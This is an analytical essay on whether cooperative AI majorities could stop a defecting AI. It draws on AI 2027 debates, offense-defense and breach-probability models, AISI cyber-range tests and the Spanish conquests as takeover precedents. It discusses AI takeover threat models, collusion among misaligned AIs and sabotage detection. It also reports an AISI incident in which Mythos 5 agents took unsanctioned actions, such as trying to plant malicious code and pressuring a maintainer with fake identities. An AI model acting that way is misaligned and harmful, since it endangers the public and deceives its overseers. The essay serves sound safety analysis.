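A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected leaks to become much rarer once AI does the research, because no people would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company made up entirely of AIs. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. The majority could therefore still stop the leader if it acted early enough.

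A coalition that outgrows an outsider also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Suppose 100 people have equal resources. Fifty-one could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such a coalition together, and a norm of respecting human interests might do the same.

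Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controls the solar system would control nearly all the available resources. It's unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take 90% of those resources or only about 60%.

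### Would everyone else's defenses stand still?

Forethought deliberately left war out of its analysis, but *AI 2027* ends with an attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objected that almost all of the benefit seems to go to the attacker. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029, yet a year later people have no effective protection against an engineered virus.

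Buterin listed defenses that developers are already working on. As a rough estimate, better air filtering and ventilation could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that quickly warn carriers by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these could cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a virus whose carriers would otherwise infect 15 people each would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters in buildings.

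These defenses don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already has a powerful position could lose it if an attack partly failed, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it.

Buterin said his argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control all the forces that provide physical security, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long run. He proposed countering manipulation by giving each person an AI loyal to them that checks what more persuasive AIs tell them.

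He also acknowledged that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else even partly keeps up. He therefore wanted AI capabilities to spread more widely, and he preferred defenses that protect everyone over a central power that hunts for threats. On this view, a cooperative majority helps if some of its members stay close to the frontier and have time to build protections, while its size matters much less.

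### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI of comparable ability could put such countermeasures in place quickly enough, but doubted that one would exist. He imagined the leading companies spending 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors. Nearly all new technology would then come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, both of which are defectors. These AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them.

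Tom Davidson suggested catching AI sabotage by asking human experts for the 50 most promising projects and comparing their list with the AI's. If the AI's list left out a great idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that experts already disagree with how AI companies set their priorities, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. He expected people to disagree too much about what an omission meant to act on it.

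More companies might not solve the problem either. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so their AIs might all fail in the same way. There would then be fewer independent checks than agents, as with the many copies of one model approving a payment.

Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people could promise that reward under laws they intend to keep. AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer a large share of future resources and might be unable to tell which AI was lying. Another commenter,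 Thane Ruthenis, thought people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence because they could not enforce it.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that a country could survive the first strike and still lose the war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still face an army of robots built in the United States and China. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the attack in the scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop defenses.

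Kokotajlo's reply is convincing for the world that *AI 2027* describes, where every leading AI is a defector and has already won people's trust. It is weaker as a general answer to Buterin, who mainly proposes preventing that concentration. The outcome depends most on whether at least one highly capable AI that keeps the norm is still independent when the danger comes.

### How long a lead has to last

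Kokotajlo thought that defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. Davidson thought a six-month lag might be fine, because a takeover that depends on new physical infrastructure could take years.

A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows how these two views fit together. One AI begins developing first, and another follows after some lag. Each needs the same amount of time to become capable of attacking or defending. The leader then prepares an attack, while the follower prepares a defense. If the leader finishes first, it permanently disempowers the follower. A single AI therefore ends up in control if

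attack time < lag + defense time

The time both AIs need to become capable cancels out, so the follower survives only if the attack takes longer to prepare than the follower's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defense. If the defense takes 30 days, the attack must take more than 90 days when the follower is 60 days behind, and more than 210 when it is 180 days behind. Someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack to take days should expect a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability of a single winner at 92% or more under one such set of guesses.

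Share of resources matters here only if it changes one of these times, so more agents in the majority help only if they reduce the lag, slow the attack or speed up the defense. Buterin's proposals aim to shorten the defense time. If filters and sensors are in place before any AI can attack, defenders do not have to catch up first.

In *AI 2027*, the path from Agent-5 to the final attack takes more than two years, while DeepCent is only a few months behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model implies that DeepCent-2 should have time to defend itself, and it does survive long enough to bargain. But the model assumes that the AIs can't avoid conflict by making a deal, whereas in the scenario a deal between the AIs dooms people.

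A lag of a given length also becomes more serious as progress speeds up. The evaluation organization METR measures how long a coding task an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to *AI 2027*, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The table shows how a follower would compare with the leader at those rates, and at a hypothetical rate of one doubling a month. The last column shows how long a lead would have to be for the leader to match 99 equal followers combined, if overall strength grew at the same rate:

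| Doubling time | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind | Follower 9 months behind | Lead needed to match 99 followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 41% | 46 months |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 21% | 27 months |
| 1 month | 13% | 2% | 0.2% | 7 months |

If we measure an AI's strength by the length of the tasks it can complete, and that length doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader almost three times as strong as each follower but far weaker than 99 of them together. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as strong as each follower. Task length is only a rough measure of strength, since an AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at winning a war or dominating a market. The comparison with 99 followers also assumes that they can combine their strength.

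Some leads between real AI companies have been short. In 2025, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that three companies had, within three months of one another, released models that were beginning to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That supports the idea that there are several strong competitors, but results on one public benchmark don't show how capable the companies' unreleased models are. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds its best systems and releases only a weaker version, so outsiders would underestimate its lead.

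Progress may also slow before a lead becomes decisive. At a multiplier of 50, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But *AI 2027* gives an example in which ordinary research would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years. At 100 times the normal speed, that point would come in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then slow down, and a follower two months behind could catch up unless the leader had already used its advantage to attack, seize resources or find a new line of research. In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids this slowdown by designing Agent-5 in a new way.

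### If the leader keeps the norm

An agent that respects human interests could also gain a decisive lead. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that a singleton could end the kind of selection that favors whatever spreads fastest. With no outside rivals, it would not have to give up its values to stay competitive, and it could limit competition among the agents under it. This is a possible answer to Hendrycks's worry that selection will favor selfish AI. Depending on its values, an agent with a decisive lead could make respect for human interests permanent even if that norm was rare at first, or end it even if nearly every other agent kept it.

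If a small lead becomes decisive, the outcome depends on which AI leads. In a summary of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the goals of superintelligent AIs "will determine the future". The share of cooperative AIs still affects the odds that the leader is a defector. If 99 of 100 AIs were cooperative and the leader were drawn at random, the chance of a defector leading would be 1%.

But a defector is more likely to lead if keeping the norm slows an AI's development. Suppose the 100 developers would reach a decisive breakthrough at random times spread evenly over a year, and safety work delays each of the 99 cooperative ones by three months. The defector then has a 25% chance of finishing before any of the others can, plus a 1% chance of finishing first after that, so the delay raises its chance of leading from 1% to 26%. Kokotajlo expects the real delay from making AI safe to be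 longer than three months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with many powerful AIs. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner leaves people with a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about 10% of the AIs would be on people's side and might protect them as part of a coalition. But people could die in wars between AIs, and if those wars were frequent enough, a single AI might be safer. The argument also assumes that the AIs' values vary independently, which Demski's point about similar training puts in doubt.

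Buterin worries that building one dominant AI would leave no way to correct it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo agrees that racing to build one should not be treated as the only option, and favors international rules for developing AGI. But he thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not need to be.

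## Cyberattack and defense: when one breach is enough

Kokotajlo's suggestion that weaker AIs may not need to be aligned is safe only if a weak defector can't do lasting harm. Computer security challenges that suggestion because, under the weakest-link rule, a small defector could beat a very large majority. How often that happens depends on the resources that attack and defense require, and how much it matters depends on what the victims can do afterwards.

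### The balance shifts as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of attack spending to the defense spending it can overcome can change a great deal as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million might not overcome $2 million. For example, half a wall along a country's border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, while a complete wall may be very hard to get past. Doubling the spending to complete the wall therefore much more than doubles the protection.

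Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, each searching at random, and the defenders repair whatever they find. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of these is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and the defenders always put in 99 times as much effort as the attacker:

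| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defenders find | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 495 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.1 |

The defenders have 99% of the resources in every row. When both sides search only a little, the defenders' work hardly matters, because they are unlikely to have found the same flaw as the attacker. More searching at first gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. With enough searching, defense wins because the number of flaws is finite and the defenders have found nearly all of them. A 99% share of resources is therefore reassuring only if it is enough to find most of the flaws.

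AI tools that find flaws more efficiently have the same effect as extra effort by both sides. In this model, they help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their own systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders from the start. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

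In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, even as both sides add weapons. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. If ten missiles come, one gets through on average, and if 100 come, ten do. More interceptors can't form a solid screen because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought swarms of defensive drones might form one, but were far from certain.

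### Is there a single balance to measure?

Security scholars have long argued about whether the offense-defense balance is a clear enough concept to use. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who thought it had no agreed definition and nobody could measure it. They compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This comparison makes sense when two armies face each other across one border. Garfinkel and Dafoe preferred in many cases to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, how they fight, and what the attacker wants.

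The Course Correct, a blog that criticizes heavy reliance on defensive technology, takes the objection further. In one example, an invader has to spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the small population can't cover the whole territory. In another, a country builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a defense against one kind of attack makes another more attractive.

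The same difficulty arises with AI agents. A majority might be good at keeping a defector out of a hospital's network but bad at finding and shutting down every copy of it. The concept is still useful, but anyone who claims that AI favors defense has to specify who is attacking what.

### A thousand sites and 32 steps

Suppose 1,000 cooperative agents each guard one site, and a defector has a 0.1% chance of breaking into each site. The chance that the defector breaches at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 100 sites the chance would be about 10%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%.

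The expected loss is 0.1% of the sites in each case. If the harm is proportional to the number of sites lost, that is tolerable. But if every site holds a copy of the same secret, one breach is as bad as a thousand, and each additional cooperative agent with access makes everyone less safe. To get the chance of at least one breach across 1,000 sites below 1%, each site's chance of being breached would have to be about 100 times lower.

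The attacker's risk of being noticed also grows with each step. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attack goes unnoticed with probability 0.95^32, or 19%. If they have a 10% chance at each step, that falls to 3%.

Noticing an attack helps much more if the defenders share what they learn. Suppose the defector tries the same 32-step attack on the 1,000 sites one after another, and as soon as anyone notices it, the attack fails and every site repairs the flaw. On average, the defector takes over only 0.24 sites before this happens, and the average would be the same with a million sites. The defector would take over about 194 of the 1,000 if the sites kept their discoveries to themselves, or if it attacked them all at the same moment, because the warning would then come too late.

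These figures are for independent sites. Real sites often run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them at once, though one patch can also fix the flaw in all of them.

### What happened in AISI's simulated attacks

The number 32 comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

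A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

Nobody was defending these networks. The models started with access to them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In the calculation above, the chance of being noticed at each step would have been zero, so the results measure only whether a model can carry out a long attack undisturbed. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. A slightly more reliable attacker can therefore finish twice as often, so the number of steps alone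 won't protect an unmonitored network for long.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

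This network had automated protection on its machines, but still no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network was small and had no real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. It added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

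There is less evidence about defended networks. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models against one and used network logs and intrusion sensors to score how far each got. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, so an attacker could afford to try many networks. But each defender could also test its own network for a few hundred dollars. The low price favors whoever runs the test first, though defenders also have to repair what the model finds.

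### 122 runs with access to the internet

In July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took in 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people and organizations.

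| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

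The agent tried to make up for its lack of authority with numbers, much like the attacker in Douceur's analysis of fake identities. It failed because the decision was made by one maintainer rather than by vote. The outcome depended on luck as well as good design, since a careless maintainer could have let the code through however careful everyone else was. AISI acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and that the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

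The activity began on July 25, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data leaving its systems until July 28. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, so the team found the problem through its general security checks.

Mythos 5 stayed within its limits in 34 of 43 runs, and a short test could easily have classified it as cooperative. The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had given them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within the limits, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Because the conditions were unusual, 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

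### How much a head start helps defenders

Developers can give defenders access to a new model before attackers have anything similar. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its research platform. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including one in its cloud setup that would have let malicious users impersonate others. The British government also began trying out frontier models to defend public services, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes.

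These results are useful, but it's hard to tell how much safer they made anyone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, safety depends on the proportion of all flaws that the defenders have found, and you can't tell from a list of repairs how many flaws are left. Organizations also differ in how quickly they repair what they find. A well-funded institute can put its security team on the problem for two weeks, while a small hospital may not have a security team.

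The head start ends when attackers get comparable models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. By its 2026 measurement, the gap had shrunk. AISI could not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Defenders may have only months to find and fix flaws that have built up over decades.

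### Do defenders have to win everywhere?

Even excellent cybersecurity would not prevent a takeover if an attacker could win in some other way. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) consider a contest between AI that could take over the world and equally advanced AI that follows its users' intentions. They propose a "single domain theorem", which states that the defense fails if offense can win in any one domain sufficient for takeover. If there were ten such domains and the defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each one, they would have only about a 60% chance of holding all ten.

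otto.barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring offense and cyberattack as moderately favoring it, but call these ratings speculative. They add that defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money and computing power. Defenders do have legal access to money and staff, and the authorities can cooperate with them openly.

The theorem is true almost by definition, and the hard question is whether a breach would be "sufficient for takeover". Most breaches are nowhere near sufficient. Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. That is a serious problem for people who depend on those services, but it doesn't give the attacker control of Britain. To turn a breach into lasting power, an attacker would also have to keep its access, gain resources and defeat the people trying to remove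 it.

Suppose an attacker has five possible routes to a takeover. If each route requires only one success, and the attacker has a 30% chance of achieving it, the chance that at least one route works is 83%. If each route requires four successes in sequence, with a 30% chance at each stage, the chance that at least one works is 4%. When an attack requires several successes in sequence, defenders can lose at many individual points and still be fairly safe.

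Having to succeed at several stages in sequence protects people far less from a brilliant defector than from a mediocre one. If the chance of success at each stage were 90%, at least one of the five routes would work more than 99% of the time. The chances may also be linked, because an AI that is good enough to get through one stage is probably good at the others.

otto.barten and Martin themselves recommend several layers of imperfect defenses. In their fictional example, a misaligned AI passes its safety tests, but separate monitoring systems notice unusual network traffic and use of computing power, and people isolate it in time. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their failures were independent. Seth Herd, who commented on the essay, thought that defenses of this kind could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and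 plan far better than people. He expected them to provide months or years of additional safety.

### Do more AI projects mean more danger?

A related argument is that if one misaligned AI can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent, as few organizations as possible should build highly capable AI, because each project could produce either kind. More projects can also make theft more likely. A thief might have a 50% chance of stealing the model of one central project, but a 70% chance of stealing at least one model from three smaller projects, even if the chance at each is only 33%.

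The draws do become risky quickly. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, ten projects have a 40% chance of producing at least one. But more projects also mean that other AIs may be there to stop it. Suppose a misaligned AI always causes a catastrophe if it is the only advanced AI. The last column shows how reliably the others would have to stop each misaligned AI for the total risk to be no higher than with one project:

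| Number of projects | Chance of at least one misaligned AI | How often the others must stop each one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

For n projects to be safer than one, each misaligned AI must succeed less than roughly 1/n of the time. Ten projects could well be safer than one if a defector usually needs a long series of successes, but they would be more dangerous if it had even a one-in-five chance of doing irreversible damage before anyone reacted.

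One good project can also help all the others. It might discover and share a better way to align AI, or produce convincing evidence that a common training method is dangerous. Skeptics reply that companies will be reluctant to give valuable methods to competitors. Demski's point about similar training also implies that if one AI is misaligned, the others meant to stop it may be too.

The answer may change over time. As long as AI has limited power to do harm, the benefits of several projects checking and learning from one another could easily outweigh the danger from one bad system. That would no longer hold if a single AI could design a weapon that kills billions of people.

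### What makes a breach irreversible

Some breaches spread by themselves. If the number of affected machines doubled every hour, one affected machine would become 64 in six hours and almost 17 million in a day. A shared fix works only if it reaches machines faster than the attack does, which supports the NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours instead of days. The NCSC also advises organizations to keep tested backups and to practice isolating damaged systems while essential services continue.

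An attacker may also take something that the victim can't get back, such as a copy of an AI model. The company can change its passwords after the theft, but the attacker still has the copy. If the model itself is the defector and has escaped to hardware nobody is watching, repairing the original breach doesn't remove it.

Recovery is hardest if the defector controls the means of recovery. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs the cybersecurity of the company that is supposed to restrain it. A defector in that position could tamper with backups and hide warnings that others need to protect themselves. Recovery is similarly hard if people rely on compromised systems to decide whether those systems are trustworthy.

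Engineered pathogens combine several of these problems. Once released, a contagious pathogen can keep spreading without the attacker having to succeed again, and no one can quickly send a repair to every human body. Defenses such as the air filters and early tests that Buterin proposed could still stop an outbreak, but they would have to be widely available beforehand because deaths can't be reversed.

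## The Spanish conquests: small forces against large populations

To turn a breach into lasting power, an attacker has to hold what it has taken against a much larger population. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are the usual evidence that a small force can do this. Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, brought them into the debate about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

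He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents and is divided against itself. In his view, it needs better technology and more strategic and diplomatic skill than its opponents, but the advantage doesn't have to be large. He therefore disputed the view that an AI with few resources could take over only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that takeover by a small AI in mildly favorable circumstances is less implausible than some people think, though he did not call it likely and acknowledged that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

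### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The empire collected tribute from many city-states but mostly let them govern themselves. One neighbor, Tlaxcala, had resisted it for decades.

The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés in September 1519 and then joined him. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), they provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the terrain and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to. The historian Camilla Townsend explains in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that they changed sides because they already had one powerful enemy and could not risk having another. Cortés, by his own account, had burned more than ten of their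 villages.

Cortés claimed that he arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, a week after reaching the capital and ruled through him for over five months. Townsend doubts this. About 500 Spaniards were living among a quarter of a million people who supplied all their food. Cortés also had a legal motive, because the war was legal in Spain if Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled. She thinks the arrest took place in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated that force and absorbed its soldiers, but the city rose against him. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died in the retreat. If Townsend is right, Cortés gained a few months of protection by holding Moctezuma but never governed the empire through him.

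The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. By Kokotajlo's figures, the final assault in May 1521 involved about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* gives the number of Spaniards as a few thousand. The city surrendered after 75 days.

### Restall's objection

The historian Matthew Restall has long argued against the story of a handful of heroic conquerors. His *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press, notes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besiegers. Most of the others were Nahuas, who shared a language with the defenders, and many had been subjects of the empire they were attacking.

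These allies could also leave, and tens of thousands went home in late June 1521 after the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more. They returned in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city, and took part in its final destruction. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. When the city fell, Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were in the best position to dominate the region. Spanish campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

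A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) complained that Restall sometimes attacks myths that few of his readers believe. Kokotajlo didn't believe this myth. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He and Restall agree on most of what happened but disagree mainly about whose victory it was.

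Restall's version also weakens the majority argument, because a small group doesn't have to defeat the majority if much of the majority will fight for it. The Tlaxcalans were pursuing their own interests and had good reason to think they were winning. Carballo traces their mistake to different political customs. A victorious Mesoamerican city usually took tribute and let the losers govern themselves, while Spain was beginning to rule its subjects directly. Tlaxcala did negotiate partial autonomy for the rest of the century, but it remained a subject of Spain.

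### Peru and the Indian Ocean

For Peru and the Indian Ocean, Kokotajlo relied on Wikipedia articles. He later read several history books and stood by his conclusions.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir a few years earlier, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, let Pizarro approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. The rest of Atahualpa's army, which was nearby, backed away, probably because it feared for Atahualpa's life and did not understand the Spaniards' weapons.

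Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. Kokotajlo's "quickly" therefore fits the capture of the center much better than the conquest of the country.

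The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. But he was trying to control trade, not to rule empires. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period, deferred to strong Asian and African states, and dominated the sea largely because those states took little interest in it. Afonso's success is good evidence that a small force can take valuable positions that stronger powers don't defend with their full strength, but much weaker evidence that it could conquer those powers.

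### Was it disease, technology or diplomacy?

Several of Kokotajlo's readers, including Matthew Barnett, thought he had overlooked the main cause, disease. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading more history. He argued that even if disease cut the opponents' strength by 90%, a force outnumbered 10,000 to 1 would still be outnumbered 1,000 to 1. The critics replied that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%.

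Smallpox reached central Mexico after Tlaxcala had joined Cortés, so it can't explain that alliance, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. It did, however, weaken Tenochtitlan during the siege. In Peru, the epidemic came before the conquest and helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited, so disease is a much stronger objection to the Peruvian case than to the Mexican one.

Townsend objects for a different reason. She thinks the gap in military technology was so large that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win. On open ground, horses, steel armor and crossbows made the Spaniards nearly invincible. In the campaign that followed their retreat, they fought for several weeks before losing a man. In reply to a similar point, Kokotajlo said that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was almost as good, and that the Spaniards were nearly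 wiped out several times.

Townsend also thinks the Spaniards would eventually have been crushed or starved without allies. In her account, technology mattered mainly because it kept the allies loyal. They had seen that their towns could not withstand Spanish attacks, and they understood that ships could bring more Spaniards. If she is right, Kokotajlo is wrong that the advantage was modest, and that is the most doubtful part of his claim. But better equipment can't be the whole explanation, because Cortés also defeated the force sent to arrest him, which was about twice the size of his own and came from the same society.

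### How much better must one fighter be?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far quality can make up for numbers. Suppose a small force of A fighters faces B opponents. Each member of the small force disables opponents at rate a, and each opponent disables members of the small force at rate b. The ratio a/b measures the small force's advantage in quality.

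In Lanchester's first model, fighters meet in single combat while the rest wait their turn. If n duels are going on at once, the losses are

dA/dt = −bn and dB/dt = −an

The small force therefore disables a/b opponents for every fighter it loses, and the two sides are evenly matched when (a/b)A = B. Under this linear law, one fighter must be 100 times as effective as each of 100 opponents to match them.

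In the second model, everyone can attack at once, as with aimed gunfire:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB², which is the square law. For one fighter to match 100 opponents (A = 1, B = 100), a/b must be 10,000, because the fighter has to disable all 100 and begins under attack from all of them. It could reach that ratio by being 100 times as deadly and 100 times as hard to disable. In these equations the fighter weakens gradually. A fighter that stays at full strength until it falls needs about half that ratio.

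The square law changes a great deal if the opponents arrive in separate groups, because the small force then has to match the sum of the squares of the groups:

| How 100 opponents arrive | Quality needed, linear law | Quality needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two groups of 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Ten groups of 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One at a time | 100 | 100 |

Recruiting opponents is even more effective than dividing them. If 50 of the 100 change sides, the two sides are even under both laws, without counting the lone fighter.

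### Which law fits the conquests?

In the open-field battles, the Spaniards fought mostly with swords and lances, so only the nearest opponents could reach them. Archers farther back could shoot, but armor made their arrows much less dangerous. These battles were closer to the linear law, which helps explain how a few hundred men could hold off thousands.

The retreat from Tenochtitlan fit the square law more closely. The Spaniards were strung out along narrow causeways, where attackers could reach them from the water and horses were of little use. This time the city's people also acted together, and the Spaniards suffered some of their worst losses.

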